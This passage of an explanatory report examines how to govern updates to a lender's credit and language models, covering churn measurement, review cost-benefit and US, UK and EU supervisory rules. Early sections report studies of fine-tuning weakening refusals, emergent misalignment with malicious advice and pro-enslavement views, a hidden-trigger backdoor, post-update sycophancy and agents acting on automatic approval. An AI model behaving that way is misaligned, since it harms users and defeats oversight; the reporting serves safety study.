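The exceptions make it hard to turn this pattern into a rule. The maths data raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after adapter training on the same maths dataset, including in Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown no such loss in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the training recipe or the tests might explain the conflict. Compliance also varied when Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, typically by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the seed determined whether the rise exceeded the 10-point threshold.

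The size of the technical change partly predicted its effect. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34–59% of harmful requests after adapter training and 54–84% after full fine-tuning on the same three instruction datasets. But an adapter trained on the wrong data was still far worse than one trained on maths.

Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to weaken refusals without making the model forget which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still told the two apart as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the model began its answer, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened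 refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

So the models seem to recognise harmful requests but act on that recognition less often. This isn't conclusive, because a probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that fine-tuning disrupts a refusal mechanism near the model's output. It also lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive hyperparameters.

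### Narrow training can have broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a broader failure than weakened refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, while the original model gave no such answers.

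The apparent purpose of the code mattered. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model didn't develop the broader problem. A reviewer who looked only at the code would have had trouble telling the two datasets apart. The 20% figure comes from a few chosen questions, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

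*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language models that keep learning after release, notes that this kind of misalignment has many unexpected triggers. It argues that developers can choose training data carefully but have much less control over what a model learns on the job, and that pre-release tests may be less informative once the model has changed. Updates to commercial products have also had unplanned side effects. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users.

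Fine-tuning the lender's language model to write clearer refusal letters could therefore affect more than their clarity. Tests for such an update should cover behaviour that nobody meant to change, such as whether the model gives the true reasons for a refusal.

### Large effects without retraining, and small effects with it

A new cut-off changes none of the model's parameters, but it changes the decision for every applicant whose score lies between the old cut-off and the new one. Suppose 6,000 of the month's 100,000 applicants have an estimated chance of repaying between 90% and 92%. If the lender raises its cut-off from 90% to 92%, it refuses all 6,000. If only 300 are in that range, the lender refuses 300 with the same edit. The lender therefore has to count the applicants in that range to know the edit's effect. Similarly, edits to prompts and configuration files have caused serious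 incidents without changing a model's weights.

Retraining, on the other hand, can replace every parameter and change very little. The table compares some of the cases above.

| Update | What changed in the model | Measured or calculated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off raised from 90% to 92% at the example lender | Nothing | 6,000 of 100,000 decisions change |
| Network retrained on slightly more mortgage data (Watson-Daniels and colleagues) | All parameters | 0.7% of predictions change |
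| Image classifier retrained with a new random seed (D'Amour and colleagues) | All parameters | 16% of predictions change |
| Llama-3.1-8B adapted to maths or medical questions (Cao and colleagues) | A small set of added weights | Compliance with harmful requests goes from 0.7% to between 0.3% and 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B adapted to general or coding instructions (Cao and colleagues) | A small set of added weights | Compliance with harmful requests goes from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% |

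A change log that recorded only the technique would have identical entries for the last two rows. A policy that reviewed retraining but exempted changes to settings would rank the first two in the wrong order.

The technical label for a change can still rule out some effects. For example, if the lender only raises its cut-off, nobody it would have refused before will now get a loan. The label also helps in choosing which tests to run. It is a poor guide to how many decisions will change, because that depends on the data, the random seed and how many people are close to the cut-off. A policy that uses labels alone to classify changes as minor will exempt some with large effects and send some trivial ones to a committee.

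### What to measure instead

The lender can measure churn by scoring the same recent applications with both versions of the model and counting the decisions that differ. This doesn't require repayment data, so the result is available on the day the refit finishes.

Churn also limits how much accuracy can have changed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) defines the effect of an update as

Δ = average loss of the new model − average loss of the old model

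where a positive Δ means the update made things worse. If the loss counts wrong decisions, cases on which the models agree add nothing to Δ, whatever the true outcome turns out to be. A refit with 0.7% churn therefore can't have reduced accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points on those cases. The reverse doesn't hold, since a refit with 10% churn may be better, worse or equally accurate.

Comparing the two versions' predictions also saves work when true outcomes are expensive to find out. If the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases, a team needs outcomes for only those 300 to learn which version made fewer errors. This shortcut works only when the loss depends on the final prediction alone. It doesn't cover calibration, so a lender that also sets interest rates from the model's probabilities would have to compare the probabilities as well.

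A churn figure is easier to interpret next to a baseline. Anil and colleagues point out that two different versions of a model should differ at least as much as two retrainings of the same version. The lender could run its usual refit twice, with different seeds or on different resamples of the data, and measure how often the two resulting models' decisions differ. If ordinary retraining changes 3% of decisions and the new candidate changes 9%, the increase probably has a cause other than chance. A person should find out whether that cause is real drift, a broken data feed, or something else.

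Reviewers can also use the extra run to decide which cases to check. Prastalo and Jablonka used one additional retraining to rank cases from least to most stable. The least stable 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the predictions that flipped.

The lender should also break the total down by direction and by group. Churn of 2% means 2,000 changed decisions a month. If these go both ways and are spread evenly across groups, the effect on any one group is small. But if they are all new refusals of applicants under 25, and 10,000 people under 25 applied that month, the update has caused one in five of them to be refused.

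Counting changed outputs is less helpful for language models, because two versions can word nearly every answer differently and mean the same thing. Comparing specific behaviours is more useful, such as how often each version refuses harmful requests or gives a wrong reason in a letter. Because the random seed can matter so much, the team should run these tests on the exact version it plans to release. A good result for last month's version, or for another run of the same training recipe, is weak evidence of how the new version will behave.

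A test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to include. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a request ended with three nonsense words. It gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When the words were added, the rate rose to 63.3%.

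## Why require human review only at retraining?

Under a simple policy, the lender would require sign-off whenever a person or a program refits the model's parameters, and let every other change go live once it passes the automated tests. The monthly refit would wait for a reviewer, but a new cut-off or a rewritten prompt would not. A change's technical label is a poor guide to its effects, so this rule will sometimes hold up a change that didn't need review. It may still be a good rule if people follow it reliably and it takes little of the reviewers' time.

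### The case for the rule, and the replies

Retraining leaves a clear record, so an auditor can count the runs and look for a sign-off for each one. *ChequeMark*, for instance, suggests a registry of every version's training date, hyperparameters, performance and status, and logs showing which version made each prediction. An auditor with those logs could find every prediction made by an unapproved version. A rule requiring review for any "material change" is harder to audit because someone has to judge what counts, and that person may want the change released.

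But other changes can leave equally good records. The lender can keep its cut-offs, prompts and configuration files in a version-control system, which stores each edit with its author and date. *State of DevOps 2019*, a report by the software-delivery research group DORA, notes that teams can also use such a system to record who approved each change. Record-keeping is therefore a reason to log every change, but not a reason to single out retraining for review.

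Another argument is that retraining can change anything the model has learned, whereas raising the cut-off can only add refusals. But retraining may change far fewer decisions than a new cut-off does. Editing a language model's prompt can also have unpredictable effects, without any retraining. If unpredictability is the reason for review, the rule should cover prompt edits too.

Reviewers are also scarce. At three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers said that caution in their risk functions could delay AI deployment, partly because too few people had the necessary skills. Several participants thought traditional model validation would become unsustainable as generative AI and AI agents spread. They disagreed about whether the current level of caution was right.

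Limited review capacity is a good reason to review only some changes, but retraining isn't necessarily the best way to choose them. If the lender's validation group can do twelve reviews a year, the monthly refits will use all of them, and nobody will review the cut-off change that causes 6,000 people to be refused. With daily refits, the rule would require 365 reviews a year.

People who receive constant requests may start to approve them without reading them. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which ask their users for permission before they act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action had gone through on automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the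 user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending people more requests can be less safe than sending fewer.

This evidence counts mainly against reviewing every refit, since a committee that sees only one a month is in a very different position. It also suggests that the content of a request matters. A reviewer learns as little from "Approve version 47?" as from an obscure command, but can investigate a request showing that the new version refuses 900 more applicants under 25.

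Finally, waiting for review keeps a stale model in use. A lender that exempts small fixes from review can respond to a sudden market change within hours. But requiring review only at retraining still delays the update meant to fix a stale model. The lender could reduce the damage by recalibrating the old model while the retrained one awaits review, although recalibration can't correct every kind of drift.

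### Three alternatives

If the lender reviewed every change instead, nobody would have to classify changes, and no team could avoid review by calling a change minor. But *The New Change Management*, the analyst firm Forrester's summary of its own research, reports no link between sending every change to a change advisory board (a committee that approves IT changes) and better availability, business results or failure rates. It does report a strong correlation between effective change management in general and better availability. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a more recent guide, advises against treating all changes equally because reviewers then have less time for the risky ones.

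Another approach is to base human review on a change's measured effect, whatever the technique. Software would measure churn, overall and for each group, and send the change to a person if churn exceeded a limit. DORA describes similar limits for ordinary software, such as a check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs too much, even if a colleague has approved it.

This policy would catch the new cut-off and let through a refit that barely changed the model's outputs. However, someone has to choose the limits, and the software can compare only what it measures. It would miss a language model that misbehaves only when a request contains a hidden trigger. It would also miss a new use for an unchanged model. If the lender started using its approval scores to set interest rates as well, the scores would be the same as before.

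The remaining option is to skip prior approval and rely on monitoring and rollback. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails because they doubted that validators could understand how increasingly complex models work internally. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) offers some support for this approach. The review, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer and less serious incidents. Participants in the FCA's workshops also stressed the need for well-tested rollback plans.

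Monitoring works best when harm appears quickly and the firm can undo it. A banking app outage is obvious within minutes, but a bad credit model may go unnoticed until repayment data arrive.

The table shows how each policy would treat three changes at the example lender, assuming the measured-effect policy has a limit of 2% of decisions.

| Policy | Refit that changes 0.7% of decisions | New cut-off that changes 6% | Refit with a fault that no test covers |
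|---|---|---|---|
| Review only retraining | Waits for review | Goes live | Waits for review |
| Review every change | Waits for review | Waits for review | Waits for review |
| Review by measured effect | Goes live | Waits for review | Goes live unless it changes more than 2% of decisions |
| Monitoring and rollback | Goes live | Goes live | Goes live and stays until monitoring detects the fault |

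The best remaining argument for reviewing every refit, given in the last column, is that a person may notice a problem nobody thought to test for. The strength of this argument depends on how often reviewers catch such problems and how much harm results from delaying the refit.

### When does a review pay for itself?

A simple rule is that a review pays when

p × q × L > C + d × s

where

- p is the chance that an update is harmful, even though it has passed the automated gate
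- q is the chance that the review catches a harmful update that the tests missed
- L is the loss if a harmful update goes live
- C is the cost of the review
- d is the delay in days
- s is the cost of each day with a stale model.

The left side is the loss the lender can expect a review to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review, including the cost of waiting for it.

Suppose 2% of the lender's monthly refits are harmful, reviewers would catch half of these, and a harmful refit would cost $1,000,000. Each review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If a review takes $4,000 of staff time and delays the refit by five days, and each day of using the outdated model costs $1,000, the total cost is $9,000, leaving a net gain of only $1,000.

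Katz recommends testing such results by doubling and halving the cost assumptions to see whether the policy changes. Doubling any one of C, d or s reverses the answer, as does halving any one of p, q or L. Katz suggests using this sensitivity to decide what is worth measuring better. With the other numbers fixed, the review is no longer worthwhile if it takes more than six days or if reviewers catch fewer than 45% of harmful refits.

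The answer is much clearer for a daily refit. One more day of data should change the model very little, so suppose p is only 0.05% and each day's delay costs $30. Each review would then be worth $250 and cost $4,150. Over a year, the lender would spend about $1.5 million on reviews to prevent about $91,000 in expected losses. A harmful update would have to cost more than $16.6 million to justify daily reviews. The lender would do better to have people approve the refitting process in advance.

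To estimate s, Katz suggests calculating the daily loss from worse forecasts, for example from holding too much stock or mispricing a promotion. A team can find out how stale its model is by regularly training a small "shadow" model on recent data. If the shadow model predicts much better than the deployed one, the world has probably changed and delay is expensive. If both predict badly, the cause may be a fault in the features, labels or pipeline. Quick retraining is then unlikely to help, and human review may be worthwhile.

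However, past performance isn't enough to set s. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that the best retraining schedule also depends on how well the models will perform in future, and proposes a way to forecast this. Katz also concedes that some organisations can't estimate the cost of staleness because its effects are too diffuse or disputed. Writing down the numbers would at least show them where they disagree.

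Requiring review can also make retraining less frequent. In Katz's example, a stale model costs $500 a day and retraining costs $1,000, so retraining breaks even after two days of staleness. Adding a $4,000 review would raise that to ten days, and each retraining would then absorb more change at once. DORA found that software releases with more approvals tended to be slower and larger, with higher failure rates. An expensive review might therefore make the updates it examines riskier.

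Better monitoring lowers L because the lender loses money only until it detects the problem and rolls back the model. If it halved L to $500,000, reviewing the monthly refit would no longer save more than it costs.

The formula leaves out some effects of review. Reviewers may block good updates, which adds to the cost, but a team may also work more carefully if it knows someone will examine the result. As with Katz's retraining rule, harm to refused applicants is easy to leave out. Where the law requires a review, the lender has to carry it out even if it costs more than it saves.

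### How often do updates go wrong?

The FCA's figures are a rough check on the lender's assumption that p is 2%. In the FCA's sample, 1.6% of all technology changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for changes that firms classed as major and 1.5% for emergency changes, so the assumed 2% is within the range.

But most of these incidents probably cost far less than $1,000,000, and only 14% affected customers. Counting only the incidents that affected customers would put p at about 0.2% and the value of a review at about $1,100, well below its $9,000 cost. The figures also cover all kinds of technology, from databases to mobile apps. A retrained model can do harm that a firm would not log as an incident, so the true rate for models could be higher.

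### How often do reviewers catch the problem?

There is no good direct estimate of q for model updates. The closest evidence comes from change advisory boards. According to the FCA, these boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected no changes in 2019. Major changes were still more than twice as likely as other changes to cause an incident.

The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without scrutiny. A board can also help without rejecting anything, for instance by asking for another test before it approves a change. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, though this is only a correlation.

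DORA's findings are less favourable to the boards. In its 2019 survey of about 1,000 people who worked in or near software delivery, respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers" if significant changes at their organisation needed approval from an external board or a senior manager. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. An earlier book by members of the same team, *Accelerate* (2018), found no correlation between the two, according to a passage quoted by Kosli, a software vendor.

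The 2.6 figure provides little evidence about q. DORA grouped respondents by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and how many changes failed. Three of these four measures concern speed or frequency, and an extra approval step tends to slow a team down whether or not it catches mistakes.

The finding on failed changes is more relevant, but the survey can't establish cause and effect. It collected data at only one point in time, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Boards could therefore be most common where failures are frequent, even if they prevent some of them. DORA also recruited respondents by asking people to pass the survey on, so the sample may not be representative. The link between approvals and performance was weaker than most others in its model, though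 still statistically significant (p < 0.05).

DORA still recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests as support, because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. This advice is harder to apply to a refit, because nobody can judge a refitted model by reading thousands of new parameters the way a colleague would read the edited lines of a program. A colleague may also share the team's blind spots and its interest in releasing the update.

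Studies of people who supervise algorithms give further reason to doubt that q is high. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. People are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and the policies then make faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

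*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a later randomised study in which 40 clinicians used MRI scans to diagnose a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.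 Those who worked alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI tended to favour men.

But even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The payments may also have affected the results, since participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

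These studies, like Green's definition of oversight, concern individual decisions. A model reviewer has days instead of minutes, sees results for thousands of cases and can run new tests. Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm and its planned human oversight before adopting it, which is closer to governance review than to the case-by-case oversight he criticises. But a reviewer who sees only the team's summary and a recommendation to approve may do little better than the people in the experiments.

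Legal requirements for human oversight don't guarantee that it works. The EU AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Act requires providers to enable a system's overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but that awareness alone may not prevent it. The duty falls on the provider even though the bias arises at the organisation that uses the system. It is also hard to prove that bias affected a particular decision, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

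A lender can get around this last problem by testing its reviewers on planted faults. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, notes that child welfare experts have corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But participants in the researchers' own experiment didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

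For example, the lender could give its reviewers 20 flawed candidates, including one trained on a broken income feed, mixed in with sound ones. If the reviewers stopped 9 of the 20, the estimate of q would be 45%, the break-even point for the monthly refit. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 66%. If they stopped only 2, the top of the plausible range would be about 30%, still below the break-even point.

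## How do financial supervisors separate recalibration from material change?

Banks were refitting credit models long before this was called machine learning, so their supervisors have had more time than most regulators to decide which changes need review. For most models, supervisors let the bank define a material change. Numerical limits appear mainly in the rules for models that determine how much capital a bank or insurer must hold against losses, because a small change to one of these models can free a lot of capital.

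### The American guidance loosens

For fifteen years the main American guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It called on banks to validate new models and material changes to existing ones, and to review every model at least once a year. It also called for change control over model code, so that only approved people could alter it and auditors could trace every edit. SR 11-7 did not define a material change. A monthly refit edits no code, so whether it was validated depended on how the bank defined that term.

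The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, the kind of model the example lender uses.

The new guidance, SR 26-2, does not explicitly call for validation of material changes. When a model's performance departs meaningfully from expectations, banks generally consider whether it needs "model adjustments, recalibration, or redevelopment". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies don't define these terms or specify which should lead to a new validation. They list the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates.

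A bank could read that phrase in two ways. It might conclude that it should validate more often when it refits often, because there is more to check. Or it might conclude that it can validate the refitting process once and then sample the models the process produces, because a validation team can't examine a new version in depth every month.

SR 26-2 still uses the word "material", but to describe the model rather than the change. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output. A model that scores 100,000 loan applications a month would rank high and so warrant more rigorous oversight. That doesn't make every change to it material, and the guidance contains no test for deciding which changes are.

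SR 26-2 also allows a bank with a pressing business need to use a model before validation is complete, if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The passage concerns new models, but the same approach would suit a refit after a sudden rise in interest rates. A lender could, for example, use the refitted model only for small loans until the reviewers finish.

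Although SR 26-2 is not enforceable, the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The flexibility of non-binding guidance makes sense for banks whose models differ widely in risk, but it gives a validation team weaker grounds for delaying an update that a business unit wants released immediately.

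SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. It would therefore cover the lender's scoring model but not the language model that drafts refusal letters. The OCC wrote in the April bulletin that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". No such request had been found by early December 2026.

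In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. (The title is the term the US government now uses for AI in general, following an executive order.) The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

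According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. How often and how independently the bank validates a system may depend on how fast the system changes and whether the bank relies on "continuously updated models". The latter matters for a bank that rents its language model, since the supplier could update the model without any action by the bank. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, although it indicates what examiners may ask about.

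### Britain's rule on small recalibrations

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has dealt more directly with models that update themselves. Its 2022 draft *Model risk management principles for banks* covered models with "dynamic calibration", meaning that software recalculates their parameters over time. The draft proposed requiring that these models' performance test results be recalculated automatically at every calibration.

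Some firms objected that this would take a lot of computing and might not be practical for every type of model, such as those used for algorithmic trading and pricing. In its response to comments (2023), the PRA dropped the separate requirement and merged the subject into its general rule on model changes. It said firms should manage the risk that a series of small recalibrations "could accumulate, when uncontrolled or unchecked, into a material change".

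Under the final rule, firms should test a model after any material change, including one that builds up over time in a dynamic model. The PRA defines a dynamic model as one that can adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change by itself in response to new inputs. The definition includes software that recalculates hyperparameters, which the 2022 draft did not mention. The lender's monthly refit would make its model dynamic, as would an automated search for better hyperparameters.

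The firms' objection is much stronger for models that recalibrate often. A trading model that recalibrates every five minutes over an eight-hour day would need 96 rounds of tests, and the results might arrive after the next calibration. A lender that refits its model once a month could rerun the tests with little effort. The PRA could have kept the original requirement for slower models, but the final rule does not distinguish between models by how often they recalibrate.

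Under the final rule, a firm still has to record the effect of each recalibration or compare the current version with an older one to know when small changes have become a material one. But it can use a simpler measure. The lender, for instance, could count changed decisions instead of running its full set of tests. As a result, the rule no longer ensures that every new version has had its performance tested.

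A lender would also find it hard to carry out the PRA's required test promptly. The test compares the model's output before and after a material change with what actually happened. The lender would have to wait a year for the repayment data, and newer versions would probably have replaced the model by then.

Firms set their own criteria for materiality and must write them into their policies. The depth of an independent review should match the importance of the change and the model's tier, a rating based on the model's materiality and complexity. For example, a small refit of an important model might get a short review, and a change of model type might get a full one. Canada's Guideline E-23 similarly links the seniority of approval to the model's risk. For a model that resets its own parameters, this approach works only if someone updates the rating as the model changes.

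The PRA's principles also cover some changes that don't alter the model itself. A "post-model adjustment" is an overlay, override or other correction to a model's output that makes up for something the model doesn't capture. These adjustments also need independent review, in proportion to their importance. A policy that covers only model files would miss a correction stored in a separate file, which would still need review. Firms should also consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model needs recalibrating or rebuilding.

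The principles have applied since May 2024, but only to firms with permission to calculate capital requirements with internal models. At those firms, they cover all kinds of models, including those unrelated to capital. The PRA originally proposed to include every bank it regulates. An amendment in April 2026, set out in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), did not change the rule on dynamic models.

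### How firms were applying it in 2025

In October 2025 the PRA held two roundtables on AI with 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), presented findings from a governance review it carried out that year.

Some firms' records contradicted their policies. For example, a firm's inventory might list its AI models as low complexity when its policy rates every AI model as at least medium. Since the tier determines how deeply and how often a firm reviews a model, a wrong entry can reduce scrutiny of every later update without anyone deciding to. The PRA also warned that a firm may underestimate its risk if it uses the same technique in many portfolios or countries but rates each model separately.

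The PRA also concluded that firms were not monitoring AI models often enough. Firms often said that the frequency depended on the model's tier, but their policies generally set no numerical limits. The PRA gave six-monthly checks as an example of an interval that may be too long for a dynamic model. At the example lender, six versions of the scoring model could go live between these checks, and they would decide 600,000 applications.

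The PRA recommended tracking changes that are not individually material. It also suggested setting measurable triggers for a new validation and having an approved fallback model ready, because an AI model's performance may deteriorate too suddenly for a firm to fix the model in time.

Reviewers might compare two versions of a model using common explanation techniques such as SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. PRA researchers found that these techniques can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as an applicant's income and debts usually are. If debt falls from second to fifth place after a refit, the model may have changed less than the ranking suggests. A stable ranking is also weak evidence that nothing important has changed. Counting the decisions that differ between versions avoids this problem because it doesn't require an explanation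 of either version.

The slides show that some firms had written a rule and then failed to follow it, but they don't give the number of firms with each weakness.

### The EU's thresholds for capital models

European banks can use their own credit risk models to calculate how much capital they need, if their supervisor gives permission. The requirement depends on the bank's risk-weighted exposures, which are its loans and other claims, with riskier ones counting for more. A model that estimates fewer defaults lowers this figure, so the bank needs less capital. Banks therefore have a financial motive to change these models, which gives supervisors a reason to examine the changes closely.

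The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 529/2014, as adopted in 2014, sorted changes to rating systems by their effect. A "rating system" here means the models and procedures for one type of lending.

| Effect of the change | What the bank had to do |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted exposures under the rating system fall by 15% or more | Get permission first |
| The whole bank's risk-weighted exposures for credit fall by 1.5% or more | Get permission first |
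| Risk-weighted exposures under the rating system fall by at least 5%, but neither limit above applies | Notify the supervisor before using the new version |
| A smaller fall, or a rise | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

Besides the numerical tests, some changes needed permission or advance notice whatever their effect. A new definition of default, for example, needed permission. The equivalent at the example lender is a new label definition, which changes what every score means.

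Suppose a bank has €40 billion of risk-weighted credit exposures, of which €2 billion come from its rating system for small businesses. It recalibrates that system after several years with few defaults, and the €2 billion falls to €1.8 billion. That is a 10% fall for the rating system and a 0.5% fall for the bank. The bank must notify its supervisor in advance but doesn't need permission. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted exposures, the recalibration frees €16 million of capital.

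If the figure had fallen to €1.68 billion instead, the 16% drop would have required permission. For a larger rating system, a much smaller percentage is enough. If the bank's mortgage models account for €20 billion of the €40 billion, a recalibration that lowers the €20 billion by 3% needs permission, because it removes €600 million, exactly 1.5% of the bank's total.

A bank also could not split one material change into several smaller ones to get round the limits. For example, it could not carry out a planned 16% reduction as two steps of about 8%. If it was unsure how to classify a change, it had to choose the category with the highest potential materiality. This is stricter than the American and British approach, in which a bank applies criteria it wrote itself.

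The ban on splitting is difficult to apply to automatic retraining because it assumes that someone planned a single change and then divided it. Twelve monthly refits, each on new data, could reduce risk-weighted exposures by 16% over a year without anyone having planned that reduction.

The regulation's preamble also left routine maintenance outside the scheme. A bank could keep its models aligned with new data as long as it stayed strictly within the methods, processes and data collection that supervisors had already approved. For the example lender, a refit with the same recipe is maintenance, and a change to the recipe needs classifying. This distinction is workable for a simple scorecard with a fixed list of inputs, but less convincing for a neural network, where the same recipe can produce versions that disagree about many individual cases.

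The EU has since drafted a replacement for the regulation, so a bank would need to check the current limits before relying on these figures.

### How insurers add up minor changes

Insurers that use their own capital models need an approved policy for classifying model changes. The models calculate the solvency capital requirement, which is meant to cover an insurer's losses over the next year with 99.5% confidence. The PRA (2018) observed that most insurers defined a major change as a given percentage change in the total requirement. It preferred policies that also set thresholds for individual risks. With only a threshold for the total, a large increase for flood claims could hide a large decrease for motor claims.

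The PRA also wanted criteria that don't depend on size, so that a fundamental change of method counts as major even if the total barely moves. Firms had to justify their limits, and the PRA suggested doing this by showing how the limits would have classified past changes. The lender could do the same with its last two years of updates. Its definition of a material change needs revising if it would have missed the update that caused the most complaints.

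According to the PRA, insurers may struggle to define when several minor changes add up to a major one. The better policies specified how to add up the effects, over what period, and what total would count as major. As a starting point, the PRA suggested adding the sizes of the effects, without letting rises and falls offset each other unless the insurer could justify it. The total would reset each year, or when the insurer received approval for a major change.

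Suppose an insurer has a requirement of £1,000 million, treats a change of 5%, or £50 million, as major, and makes four minor changes in a year. The 5% is an assumption, because the PRA gave no figure.

| Change | Effect on the requirement | Net total | Total ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims data | +£20m | +£20m | £20m |
| Revised storm estimates | −£15m | +£5m | £35m |
| New inflation assumption | +£10m | +£15m | £45m |
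| Recalibrated link between two risks | −£10m | +£5m | £55m |

The fourth change takes the running total past £50 million, so the combined changes count as major. The requirement has risen by only £5 million, so a policy based on the net effect would not have triggered a review.

This method suits models that change a few times a year. For a model that changes often, random variation alone can reach the limit. If each of the lender's monthly refits moved its approval rate half a percentage point up or down, the total would be six points after a year, even if the rate ended where it began. Because the count restarts each year, the method can also miss gradual change. If changes raised an insurer's requirement by 4% every year, the count would never reach 5%, but the requirement would be more than 12% higher after three years.

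### What falls outside these rules

The rules for capital models measure a change by its financial effect, and the EU's numerical limits applied only to changes that reduced risk-weighted exposures. A model could therefore start rating borrowers as much riskier without exceeding those limits. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop banks from holding too little capital, but for loan applicants, a model that overestimates risk may be more harmful than one that underestimates it.

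The broader American and British guidance has a similar focus. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The PRA counts the number of customers a model affects when it rates the model's importance, and it expects firms to keep inappropriate bias out of their data. But neither sets a threshold for changed decisions or for changes that mainly affect one group. Suppose a refitted model refuses twice as many applicants under 25 and approves more older ones, leaving expected losses and total lending the same. A bank that defined materiality by financial effect could treat this as a minor update. Discrimination law might still apply, but it wouldn't necessarily prompt a review before the new version went live.

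A new approval cut-off can also fall outside model oversight. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The PRA asks firms to consider applying its principles to decision rules that are both important and complex, and a single cut-off is not complex. The change that caused 6,000 extra refusals at the example lender might therefore not count as a model change in either country. A bank would probably send it to whoever sets its lending policy. They may know a lot about credit losses, but they may not have compared the decisions before and after the change.

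The guidance also covers new uses of an unchanged model, a change that comparing outputs would miss. Under SR 26-2, when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, sound practice is to consider further analysis and to review whether existing controls are adequate. The PRA also expects firms to monitor for such extensions.

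## Can retraining be approved before it happens?

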